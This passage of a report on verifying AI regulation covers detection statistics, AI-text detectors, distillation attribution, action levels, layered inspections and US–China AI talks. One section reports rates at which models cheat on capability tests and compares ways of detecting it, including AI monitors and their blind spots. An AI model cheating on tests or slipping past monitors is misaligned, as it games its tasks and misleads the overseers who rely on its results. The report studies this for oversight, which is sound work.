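Checking a limit on outputs only requires counting what a model produces, so the verifier does not have to estimate what would have happened without AI. Counting is still difficult because the forbidden outputs may be too rare to appear in a sample of reasonable size, and many of them look like lawful ones.

Lawmakers have mostly avoided numerical limits, as in the European ban on nudifier systems. Article 50 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images and sound in a machine-readable way that is reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". It also requires publishers to disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Neither requirement sets a measurable rate. Because of the exception,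 publishing the same paragraph without disclosure can be lawful or unlawful depending on whether an editor read it, and analysing the text can't show whether one did.

### Proving that an output is rare

Suppose a regulator did set a limit of one harmful answer in 100,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when n × p is about 3. After n clean trials, the verifier can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that

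p < 3 / n

Under the statistical rule of three, a verifier needs 300,000 trials without a harmful answer to show that the rate of harmful answers is below 1 in 100,000. If one harmful answer appears, the multiplier rises from 3 to about 4.7, and the verifier needs about 474,000 trials in total with no second harmful answer.

Small tests are weak evidence that a detector rarely raises false alarms. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the sources that AI search engines cite, tested two detectors of AI-written text on 200 human-written texts and reported a false-alarm rate of zero. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, more than half of the flags could be false in a collection where 1 per cent of the texts were AI-written.

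The same rule weakens a finding by Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*. They searched astronomy papers for statements disclosing the use of AI and found them in 0.81 per cent of papers from 2025. They also checked 150 papers without a detected statement and found no missed disclosures, which means the search missed a disclosure in less than 2 per cent of such papers. But 2 per cent is more than twice 0.81, so as many as 2.8 per cent of papers could contain a disclosure.

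The trials also have to be independent. If the 300,000 questions are reworded versions of 300 originals, and the model treats every version of a question the same way, the verifier has effectively run 300 trials and can rule out only rates above 1 per cent.

Nobody can read 300,000 answers quickly, so the verifier will probably use a classifier to pick out the harmful ones. If the classifier finds 90 per cent of them, the verifier needs about 333,000 answers instead of 300,000. If it also flags 1 per cent of harmless answers, people have to read about 3,300 false alarms before they can declare the sample clean.

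### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

When there are too many flags to read, the verifier can estimate the true share from the flagged share. If x is the true share, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the classifier flags x × d + (1 − x) × f of all outputs. Solving for x gives

true share = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the classifier flags 1.2 per cent of outputs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and a detection rate of 90 per cent. The true share is (1.2 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 0.22 per cent. If the false-alarm rate is actually 1.2 per cent, the true share is zero. If it is 0.8 per cent, the true share is 0.45 per cent. An error in the detection rate matters much less here. With a detection rate of 60 per cent instead of 90, the true share rises only from 0.22 to 0.34 per cent.

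To measure a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent to within 0.1 points, the verifier has to run the classifier on about 38,000 outputs known to be harmless. Even then, the true share of harmful outputs could be between 0.11 and 0.34 per cent.

Correcting for a detector's false alarms works better when the forbidden or regulated output is common. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million web pages and estimated that 24 per cent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Their open detector flagged 1,593 of 20,100 pages (7.9 per cent) from before AI writing became common, while a commercial detector flagged two. They estimated the open detector's false-alarm rate separately for different languages, kinds of site and lengths of text, because it made more mistakes on some pages than on others.

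The correction seems to have left some error. For 2019, when hardly anyone could have used AI to write a web page, Visokay and colleagues estimate that between 0.8 and 4.9 per cent of pages contained AI text, depending on how well connected the site was. An error of a few percentage points would make a limit of 1 per cent impossible to check, though it makes little difference to an estimate of 24 per cent.

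### Two tests of cheating

The cheating that distorts capability tests is also an output that a regulator might want to limit. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published cheating rates for many models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. The rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Marking errors could hardly explain a gap that large.

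The low figure is harder to interpret because an average can hide frequent cheating in one scenario. The test covers 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would average 0.8 per cent. How often it cheated in real use would then depend on how often users created that situation. Gray Swan argues that the rate should be very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. At 0.8 per cent, an agent with 100 opportunities has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once.

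IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports results from another test, CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11 per cent of the time on CheatBench but 4.1 per cent at Gray Swan, so under a legal limit of 5 per cent it would pass one test and fail the other. It was by far the most honest model on CheatBench, but four OpenAI models did better than it at Gray Swan. The two tests may not have covered the same OpenAI models, however. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating, so a regulator would have to specify the instructions as well as the tasks.

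Somebody also has to recognise the cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting it on programming tasks: running extra tests the model had not seen, checking whether it had edited the test files, and asking another AI model to judge. The AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the extra tests added very little.

AISI also used an AI monitor to measure cheating in its cyber tests. To check how many cases the monitor missed, AISI ran it on examples that staff had found by hand. If people tend to find the obvious cases, this check makes the monitor's detection rate look too high and the cheating rate corrected for missed cases too low. AISI calls its figures lower bounds for this kind of reason. NIST describes its own figures as a record of what its tool detected, which may differ from how the models behave.

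### Recognising a single AI-written text

Software can now identify many AI-written texts individually. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave general-purpose models one text at a time and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 per cent of the texts that AI had written entirely, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 also recognised 97 per cent and flagged none of the human ones. (One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker.)

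By the rule of three, Pangram's false-alarm rate on such texts is below about 0.03 per cent. If one text in 100 were AI-written, at least about 97 per cent of Pangram's flags would be correct. Detection this accurate is recent. In the same study, GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 55 per cent at judging who had written the prose, compared with 94 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Checking is also fairly cheap, at about $8,100 for 300,000 texts with GPT-6.1 Sol.

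The false-alarm rate is less certain for new writing. On news articles published after the models' release, the models flagged 0.5 to 5 per cent of those Pangram classified as human-written. Desai and colleagues could not establish how many of these flags were wrong, because nobody knows for certain who wrote the articles.

Texts that a person wrote and a model then edited are much harder to classify. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a test on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither Pangram nor its competitor GPTZero flagged any of the originals. After a model lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64 per cent and GPTZero 38 per cent. Pangram's 64 per cent is a detection rate if a journal requires authors to disclose any help from AI, but a false-alarm rate if the journal allows AI polishing.

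Benchmarks and detectors also differ on how much AI editing counts. Desai and colleagues counted as AI prose some texts from a set in which the model had typically changed only 2 per cent of the words, whereas Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. A disclosure rule would have to define how much editing counts before anyone could measure compliance.

Counting doubtful cases as AI-written can cause many more false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted texts it had labelled "mixed" and accepted its low-confidence labels. They could not measure how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because they did not know which applicants had used AI.

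Comparing two detectors does not solve this problem. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classified as human 108 of 500 articles that an older version of Pangram had flagged as AI. The comparison cannot show whether Pangram wrongly flagged some human writing or GPTZero missed some AI text.

### Estimating a share from word use

Researchers can estimate how many texts in a large collection were written with AI, even when they cannot tell which ones, because AI models use certain words more often than people do. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) introduced a widely copied method that compares the number of texts containing such a word with the number expected from earlier years.

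Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, developed the method further. Let q be the share of texts that contain a word, h the share of human-written texts that would contain it, and a the share of AI-assisted texts that do. Then

AI-assisted share = (q − h) / (a − h)

This is the same correction used for a classifier, with the word serving as a very poor classifier whose false-alarm rate is h and whose detection rate is a.

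For example, if the trend from 2018 to 2022 had continued, 33 per cent of biomedical abstracts in December 2025 would have contained the word "these", but 50 per cent did. Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted abstracts contain the word, but it cannot exceed 100 per cent, so at least (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 25 per cent, of all abstracts must be AI-assisted. To get closer to the true share, Holzwarth and colleagues looked for texts that contained any of a large set of such words. Nearly every AI-assisted text contains at least one of them, so the minimum calculated this way is close to the true share. They estimated that authors had used AI in 68 per cent of abstracts and 89 per cent of full papers that month.

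The word "these" is almost useless for telling whether a single abstract was AI-assisted. If 68 per cent of abstracts are AI-assisted, the figures above imply that about 58 per cent of those contain the word. Finding it in a particular abstract raises the probability of AI help only from 68 to 79 per cent. But among 10,000 abstracts, chance typically moves the share containing the word by about half a percentage point, so an excess of 17 points is far too large to be due to chance.

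The main uncertainty is how people would write today if AI models did not exist. Saad and Ting applied a related method to 207,111 astronomy papers and estimated that 54 per cent of those from 2025 were AI-assisted, with a statistical error of 8 percentage points either way. That estimate assumes that the marker words would have kept spreading at their pre-2020 pace without AI. If their use had instead stopped growing in 2020, the estimate would be about 80 per cent. Analysing more papers would not reduce this uncertainty, because nobody can observe how common the words would be today without AI.

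They also ran the older method on words that AI models are unlikely to overuse, such as "galaxy" and "temperature". It implied that 51 per cent of papers were AI-assisted, compared with 47 per cent for the real marker words. This happened because papers had become longer, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. Saad and Ting avoid most of this error by counting how often the words occur per thousand words of text.

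The 89 per cent estimate for full biomedical papers may be too high for the same reason. Holzwarth and colleagues avoided this problem by using 255-word passages. They found signs of AI in 68 per cent of passages from discussion sections and 32 per cent from methods sections. Surveys offer some independent support. In one from mid-2025, more than 70 per cent of researchers said they used AI to help with writing.

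Estimates for other fields in 2025 are lower. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) gives 41.9 per cent, and *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) gives 26.9 per cent. The second study subtracts the expected share but doesn't correct for AI-assisted texts that lack the chosen words, so its figure is probably too low. The choice of words also matters. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) warns that words that work well for full papers may be too rare in abstracts.

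The method is also getting weaker. Saad and Ting estimate that AI-assisted papers used the marker words 3.5 times as often as other papers in 2023 but only 1.5 times as often in 2026. Authors began to avoid "delve" after it became notorious. People may also pick up the marker words from their reading, which would make human writing look AI-assisted. To correct for the weakening signal, Saad and Ting rely on 392 papers whose authors disclosed using AI. If those authors used the marker words twice as often as authors who used AI without disclosing it, the estimate for 2025 would rise by 22 points.

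A journal could therefore show that most of its authors were ignoring a disclosure rule without being able to prove that any particular author was.

### Harm that no single answer reveals

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they are not typical, so nobody can calculate a misuse rate from them.

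In one case, an app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, these personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments. The violation was in what the studio told its customers, which Claude's output did not show, so a classifier that judged one conversation at a time would have found little to flag.

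Dangerous biology presents a similar problem. Two of the cases involved toxins that could be developed into painkillers or incapacitating weapons. Anthropic's safety classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is mainly meant to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intentions in such work, and that providers need to know who the user is and where they work.

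Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The count does not include an estimate of what the search missed. Some users went through services that keep no record of the content, so a verifier who sampled stored outputs would never see theirs.

### Tracing bulk copying to a company

Providers face the same difficulty when a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk for distillation, because each request can look normal. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt is a concern only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

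In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of obtaining more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had accused seven companies and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The number of exchanges per account shows that the campaigns worked very differently.

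| Campaign in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Zhipu, over ten days | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
| Moonshot, over ten days | 5,380 | Nearly 300,000 | About 6 |

An account that spreads 860 requests evenly over 24 hours sends one about every 100 seconds. American security agencies list use without idle periods as a warning sign that someone is copying a model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A company that processes documents automatically may also send requests around the clock, so this sign alone will cause false alarms. The agencies suggest moving suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them. An honest customer flagged by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing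 why.

Six requests a day is ordinary use. According to ThePrint, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed its own customers' live conversations to Claude and used the answers as training data. Those requests also looked ordinary because real people had written them. Neither the volume nor the content would have exposed such an account, so Anthropic had to link the accounts to one another.

Anthropic used evidence from outside the conversations to identify the company behind each campaign in its February report. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and synchronized their requests, and Anthropic traced request metadata to particular researchers. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, the timing matched the company's published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, the accounts moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24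 hours. Some of these clues are weak on their own, since any heavy user might switch to a new model quickly. Combined with matching IP addresses and reports from other providers, they make a fairly strong case, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic has not published the underlying records.

The American government supports the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, five of which are among Anthropic's seven. The agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' data, so their report is not clearly independent confirmation. The agencies recommend that providers compare records, because copiers spread their requests over several models and cloud services. China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies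 warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

A model trained on another model's outputs may itself provide some public evidence of the copying. When Desai and colleagues asked frontier models which laboratory's model had written a text, the models usually mistook text from Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's. That fits the agencies' statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude. But about a quarter of web pages now contain AI text, so a model could pick up some of Claude's style from ordinary web data.

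Some copying leaves no suspicious traffic. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have also bought records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. The provider's logs then show only genuine customers, and the provider never sees the sale that would be evidence of copying.

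## When should a regulator act on an ambiguous reading?

Power readings, test scores and account logs usually give a regulator a probability that someone broke the rules, not proof. The reading at which the regulator acts, called the action level, should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do and how much a missed violation would do.

### The cost of each mistake

A false accusation costs an honest operator money, damages its reputation, and makes others less willing to cooperate. A missed violation allows the harm the limit was supposed to prevent and weakens deterrence, because other operators learn they can get away with cheating.

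Let q be the probability, given the reading, that the operator broke the limit. If a false accusation costs A and a missed violation costs M, acting is cheaper on average when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × A, which means

q > A / (A + M)

Suppose a regulator uses the radiation detector from earlier to check 1,000 plants. The background is well known, at 100 counts, and scatters by 10. Twenty of the plants release enough to add 30 counts, and for simplicity their readings also scatter by 10. A false accusation costs $10 million, and a missed violation costs $200 million.

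| Excess at which the regulator acts | Honest plants accused | Violators missed | Total cost | Chance that a plant with exactly this reading is a violator | Penalty needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 counts | 302 | 0.1 | $3.0 billion | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 18 counts | 35 | 2.3 | $0.8 billion | 5% | 1.2 |
| 31 counts | 1 | 10.8 | $2.2 billion | 71% | 2.2 |
| 38 counts | 0.1 | 15.8 | $3.2 billion | 95% | 4.7 |

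The total cost is lowest if the regulator acts at 18 counts, but a plant with that reading is 95 per cent likely to be innocent. The regulator has good reason to look further, but few courts would fine a plant on such evidence. If the regulator waits until it is 95 per cent sure of a violation, nearly four in five violators escape.

The best level also depends heavily on the cost estimates. If a missed violation cost $10 billion, as an AI catastrophe easily might, the best level would fall to 5 counts and the regulator would wrongly accuse about 300 plants.

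The last column of the table reflects the operator's incentives. If cheating raises the chance of punishment from f, the false-alarm rate, to d, the detection rate, a penalty deters when (d − f) × penalty is greater than the gain from cheating. False alarms therefore weaken deterrence too, since a plant that may be fined anyway has less to lose by cheating. The number of violators also depends on the regulator's threshold and the penalty. If the regulator acts only at 38 counts and the penalty is three times the gain, the penalty won't deter cheating, and there will soon be more than 20 violators.

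### From a question to a penalty

A regulator can do better by first inspecting suspect plants, which is cheaper than accusing them. Suppose an inspection costs $1 million, finds 90 per cent of violations and never leads to a false accusation. Inspecting every plant with an excess above 11 counts would then mean about 150 inspections and 2.5 missed violations, for a total cost of about $0.66 billion, which is less than the best result in the table.

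For AI, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly demanding steps. The verifier first asks for an explanation, ideally through a standing commission of experts from both sides, which arms control researchers have found useful. If doubts remain, it investigates the suspicious facility more closely, for example by re-running a larger sample of its declared work. It can then ask for more access than usual. The operator's own employees might read the declared code, and the verifier's staff would read it only as a last resort.

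In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off its chips during the investigation. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, a pause would cost a facility with 100,000 chips about $4.8 million a day, so two weeks would cost far more than the false accusation in the example. Finally, when the evidence is ambiguous, governments could impose part of a penalty, or impose the full penalty with some probability. Otherwise an operator could commit many small violations, each too doubtful to punish.

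These steps work best when the parties agree on them beforehand. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American online defence magazine, proposes that governments decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be. It describes the rival figures of three and seven inspections in 1963 as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. A government that makes this judgement only after an alarm will be tempted to base it on which country is accused.

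### Replacing a measurement with a duty

A rule can also put the burden of proof on the operator. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors may presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The rule can also make the refusal itself a violation, so that the verifier doesn't need to establish what the party did. The American chip rule of November 2026 uses a similar presumption against data centres that withhold information about their customers.

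A duty to keep records works the same way. Nobody can measure what a chip computed last month, but an inspector can easily see that the log is missing. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data from AI use adds only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing it. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because the data may include medical records or state secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the data for only a few days when nothing looks wrong, letting large customers store their own, or storing only a random sample.

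Honest operators lose records too, so the rule has to tolerate some gaps. If it allowed one record in 10,000 to be missing, the facility with 100,000 chips could leave about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP a year unexplained. That is well below the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban but 12 times its monitoring threshold.

A duty to report can also help with attribution. When a tenant trains a forbidden model in a rented data centre, it may be impossible to prove whether the cloud company or its government knew. Baker and colleagues would require both to report violations they find. A report would point to the tenant, and the absence of a report would suggest that whoever should have reported was involved. This is fair only if the cloud company could have noticed the violation, because otherwise a company deceived by its tenant would look guilty.

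### Do six layers of evidence add up?

If one kind of evidence is ambiguous, several kinds together may not be. Baker and colleagues sort the methods for AI into six layers:

- security features built into the AI chips
- taps that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs, combined with re-running declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
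- national intelligence agencies

A complete layer would check that declared work took place and obeyed the rules, that known facilities did no other work, and that no hidden facilities exist. The layers are described as "largely independent".

Suppose six layers err independently and each misses half of all violations. All six would miss the same violation only 1.6 per cent of the time (0.5⁶). But if each layer also wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest operators, at least one layer will flag 26 per cent of them. A verifier who waits for at least two layers to flag an operator would act against only 3 per cent of honest operators and still catch 89 per cent of violators.

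The multiplication fails if one weakness can defeat every layer. Let c be the chance that a violator has found such a weakness, and m the chance that a layer misses a violation otherwise. The chance that all six miss is

c + (1 − c) × m⁶

If c is 10 per cent and each layer still misses half of all violations overall, m is 0.44 and the result is 10.7 per cent, nearly seven times the figure for independent layers. Adding six more layers with the same weakness would still leave it above 10 per cent.

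Some layers share weaknesses. Whistleblowing and interviews, and to a lesser extent intelligence work, depend on how many people know about a violation. OpenAI listed 85 core contributors to GPT-4. If each of 85 people had an independent 2 per cent chance of revealing a secret, the secret would come out 82 per cent of the time. With ten people, the figure is 18 per cent. As AI takes over more of the engineering, developers will need fewer people, and these layers will weaken together. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the problem but expect that building data centres and overseeing the work will still require some staff.

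The technical layers share some weaknesses. The taps and the sensors both need secure chips to analyse what they record, so a corrupt supplier could compromise both. All three technical layers also focus on specialised AI chips, so they would all fail if developers learned to train powerful models on thousands of ordinary consumer devices. Baker and colleagues reply that whistleblowers might still expose such a network. However, automation could leave fewer people to blow the whistle.

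A violator will also look for the easiest way to evade the checks. Suppose all six layers can detect secret work in a known facility but only two can find a hidden one. The violator will build a hidden facility and, on the same assumptions, escape 25 per cent of the time. This is a concern for the layer built into the chips, which would deal with hidden sites by using chips that refuse to run unapproved work. Somebody first has to track down the chip factories and the older chips without this feature. Baker and colleagues expect that to take people and satellite images, so this layer partly relies on the others.

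Dependence between layers can also help the verifier. For example, whistleblowing makes the hardware harder to corrupt, because tampering with a chip's design takes engineers, and one of them may report it. Six layers are certainly better than one, but nobody has fully built the technical ones or tested how a single determined state would attack all six at once, so there is no sound basis yet for multiplying their error rates.

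### More assurance exposes more secrets

Gathering extra evidence also carries risks for the operator. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor may need to know how many chips a facility has, how they are connected and how busy they are. War on the Rocks warns that a rival could use this information to learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which buildings are used for military work. The article draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because access that shows whether a state is complying can also show where it is vulnerable.

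Ambiguity is worst when forbidden and lawful work share a building. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from a distance. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector has to go inside to find out which. AI data centres are in between, because large ones are easy to see but do many kinds of work.

The AI tools that help a monitor spot a forbidden run can also reveal a laboratory's plans by combining harmless-looking reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. A government also has to consider what a rival's future tools might extract from data it hands over today. Sharing less data leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more intrusive checks. War on the Rocks concludes that progress on one part of verification can set back another.

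Supporters of verification reply that a monitor can test secret data without seeing it. The operator could put its models and records into a computer that runs only a program both sides have approved and reports only "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues also describe a shared computing centre where the verifier supplies and protects the chips while the operator controls everything that leaves the building. The UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests on secure hardware in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

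Pass-or-fail results address well the fear that inspectors will steal a model, because nobody can smuggle hundreds of gigabytes of weights out through a few of them. But the hardware that would produce these results is not yet secure enough to withstand an attack by a state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. A rival could also learn when each training run took place if each run produced its own "pass". Reporting at fixed intervals, whether or not any training happened, would hide the dates.

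Secrets are harder to protect after an ambiguous reading, because the next steps require the operator to reveal more. A false alarm may therefore expose secrets, and a verifier who wants them has a reason to exaggerate its suspicions. This is an argument for setting a higher action level when rivals verify each other than when a government verifies its own companies, and for letting a third party judge whether a reading justifies closer inspection.

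### Moving a limit away from the background

If most readings near a limit are ambiguous, changing the limit may be better than continuing to argue about readings. The table uses the 1,000-chip building from earlier sections, which performs about 10²⁴ FLOP of lawful work a month.

| Remedy | Example | What becomes easier | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | Ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²² | A forbidden run takes the whole building a month instead of seven hours | Smaller runs may also be dangerous |
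| Measure something else | Cap the number of chips an operator may own | The verifier only has to find and count chips | The cap also restricts harmless work |
| Restrict the background | Allow only inference in some buildings, on small groups of chips with slow links between them | Any large training run there is suspicious | Operators cannot move chips freely between tasks |
| Require declaration | Allow large runs if the operator announces them and accepts monitoring | An undeclared run is a violation whatever its purpose | Other countries get a warning, but development continues |

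Raising the limit is the simplest remedy, but it may not work for long. Baker and colleagues think no rule can indefinitely prevent violations that use a fixed amount of computing, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They would use verification mainly to watch the most advanced models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before similar abilities spread.

A cap on chips mostly avoids the need to tell training from inference. Baker and colleagues note that the verifier would not need to know how the chips are used, only that there are no others. This also protects secrets, but hidden sites would be as hard to find as before. Restricting the ordinary activity that makes readings ambiguous can also work, as when makers of medical isotopes agreed to release less xenon, but it is much easier when those who have to change lose little. It would be harder with cloud companies,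 which earn money by moving chips to whichever customers need them.

War on the Rocks examines the last remedy as a US–Chinese agreement. Each country would announce training runs above a set size in advance, and a jointly governed office would compare records of chip use with lists of known chips. According to the article, this is a weaker bargain than a cap on abilities but reduces the danger of surprise. A developer would have less reason to hide a run it is allowed to carry out. The verifier would still have to detect undeclared runs, so the threshold has to be well above the background here too. Such an agreement looks more achievable than a ban for rivals who both intend to keep developing AI.

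### The case for starting now, and the case against

Early work on verification can be justified before the methods are ready. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, urged the United States to speed up the development of verification technology so that governments that distrust each other can make agreements later. They are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm, but they argue that if it became necessary, their preferred way of doing it would be impossible without preparation. The research costs little compared with the risk. One programme on chip-based guarantees received $4.1 million in 2024, roughly what it costs to rent 100,000 chips for a day. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little new technology, and a limit on only the very largest training runs can tolerate errors that would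 make a stricter limit unworkable.

The strongest sceptical argument is that monitoring cannot create a shared interest in restraint, as War on the Rocks accepts. If a country believes that a lead in AI will give it a lasting and decisive advantage, it has no reason to warn its rivals, however good the instruments are. More efficient algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit, so a government might accept inspections and reveal some of its secrets, yet still not get the safety it expected in return.

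A clear obligation also has to exist before anyone can verify it. In 2026 President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security News Wire article by a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States, examines the accord. The law requires that committee's own agreements with companies to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord states only that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, so no reading could show that a company had broken it.

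The supporters make a convincing case for research and trials, which would be useful even without a treaty. The sceptics are right that this does not make a strict treaty likely soon, because governments would still have to want an agreement, even though better instruments can make one less burdensome.

### What the United States and China have agreed

By early December 2026 the US and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not announced any limit on training or any inspections. The White House published both commitments on 25 September, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed them in *Urgent* (2026).

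The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the warning system was not yet operating in mid-November and that senior officials mostly contacted each other directly. The governments also had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

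Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account was more general, with Xinhua reporting that Xi had called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

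Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But at the summit he also opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding. They have not yet defined a "major" operation or said how much a person must do. From outside, an attack that an officer approved after two seconds looks the same as one that a machine launched alone. Only internal military records could show the difference, and few governments would share those with a rival.

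The incident channel requires much less of both sides. If it starts working, each government will at least have somewhere to send a question about an ambiguous reading before making an accusation.
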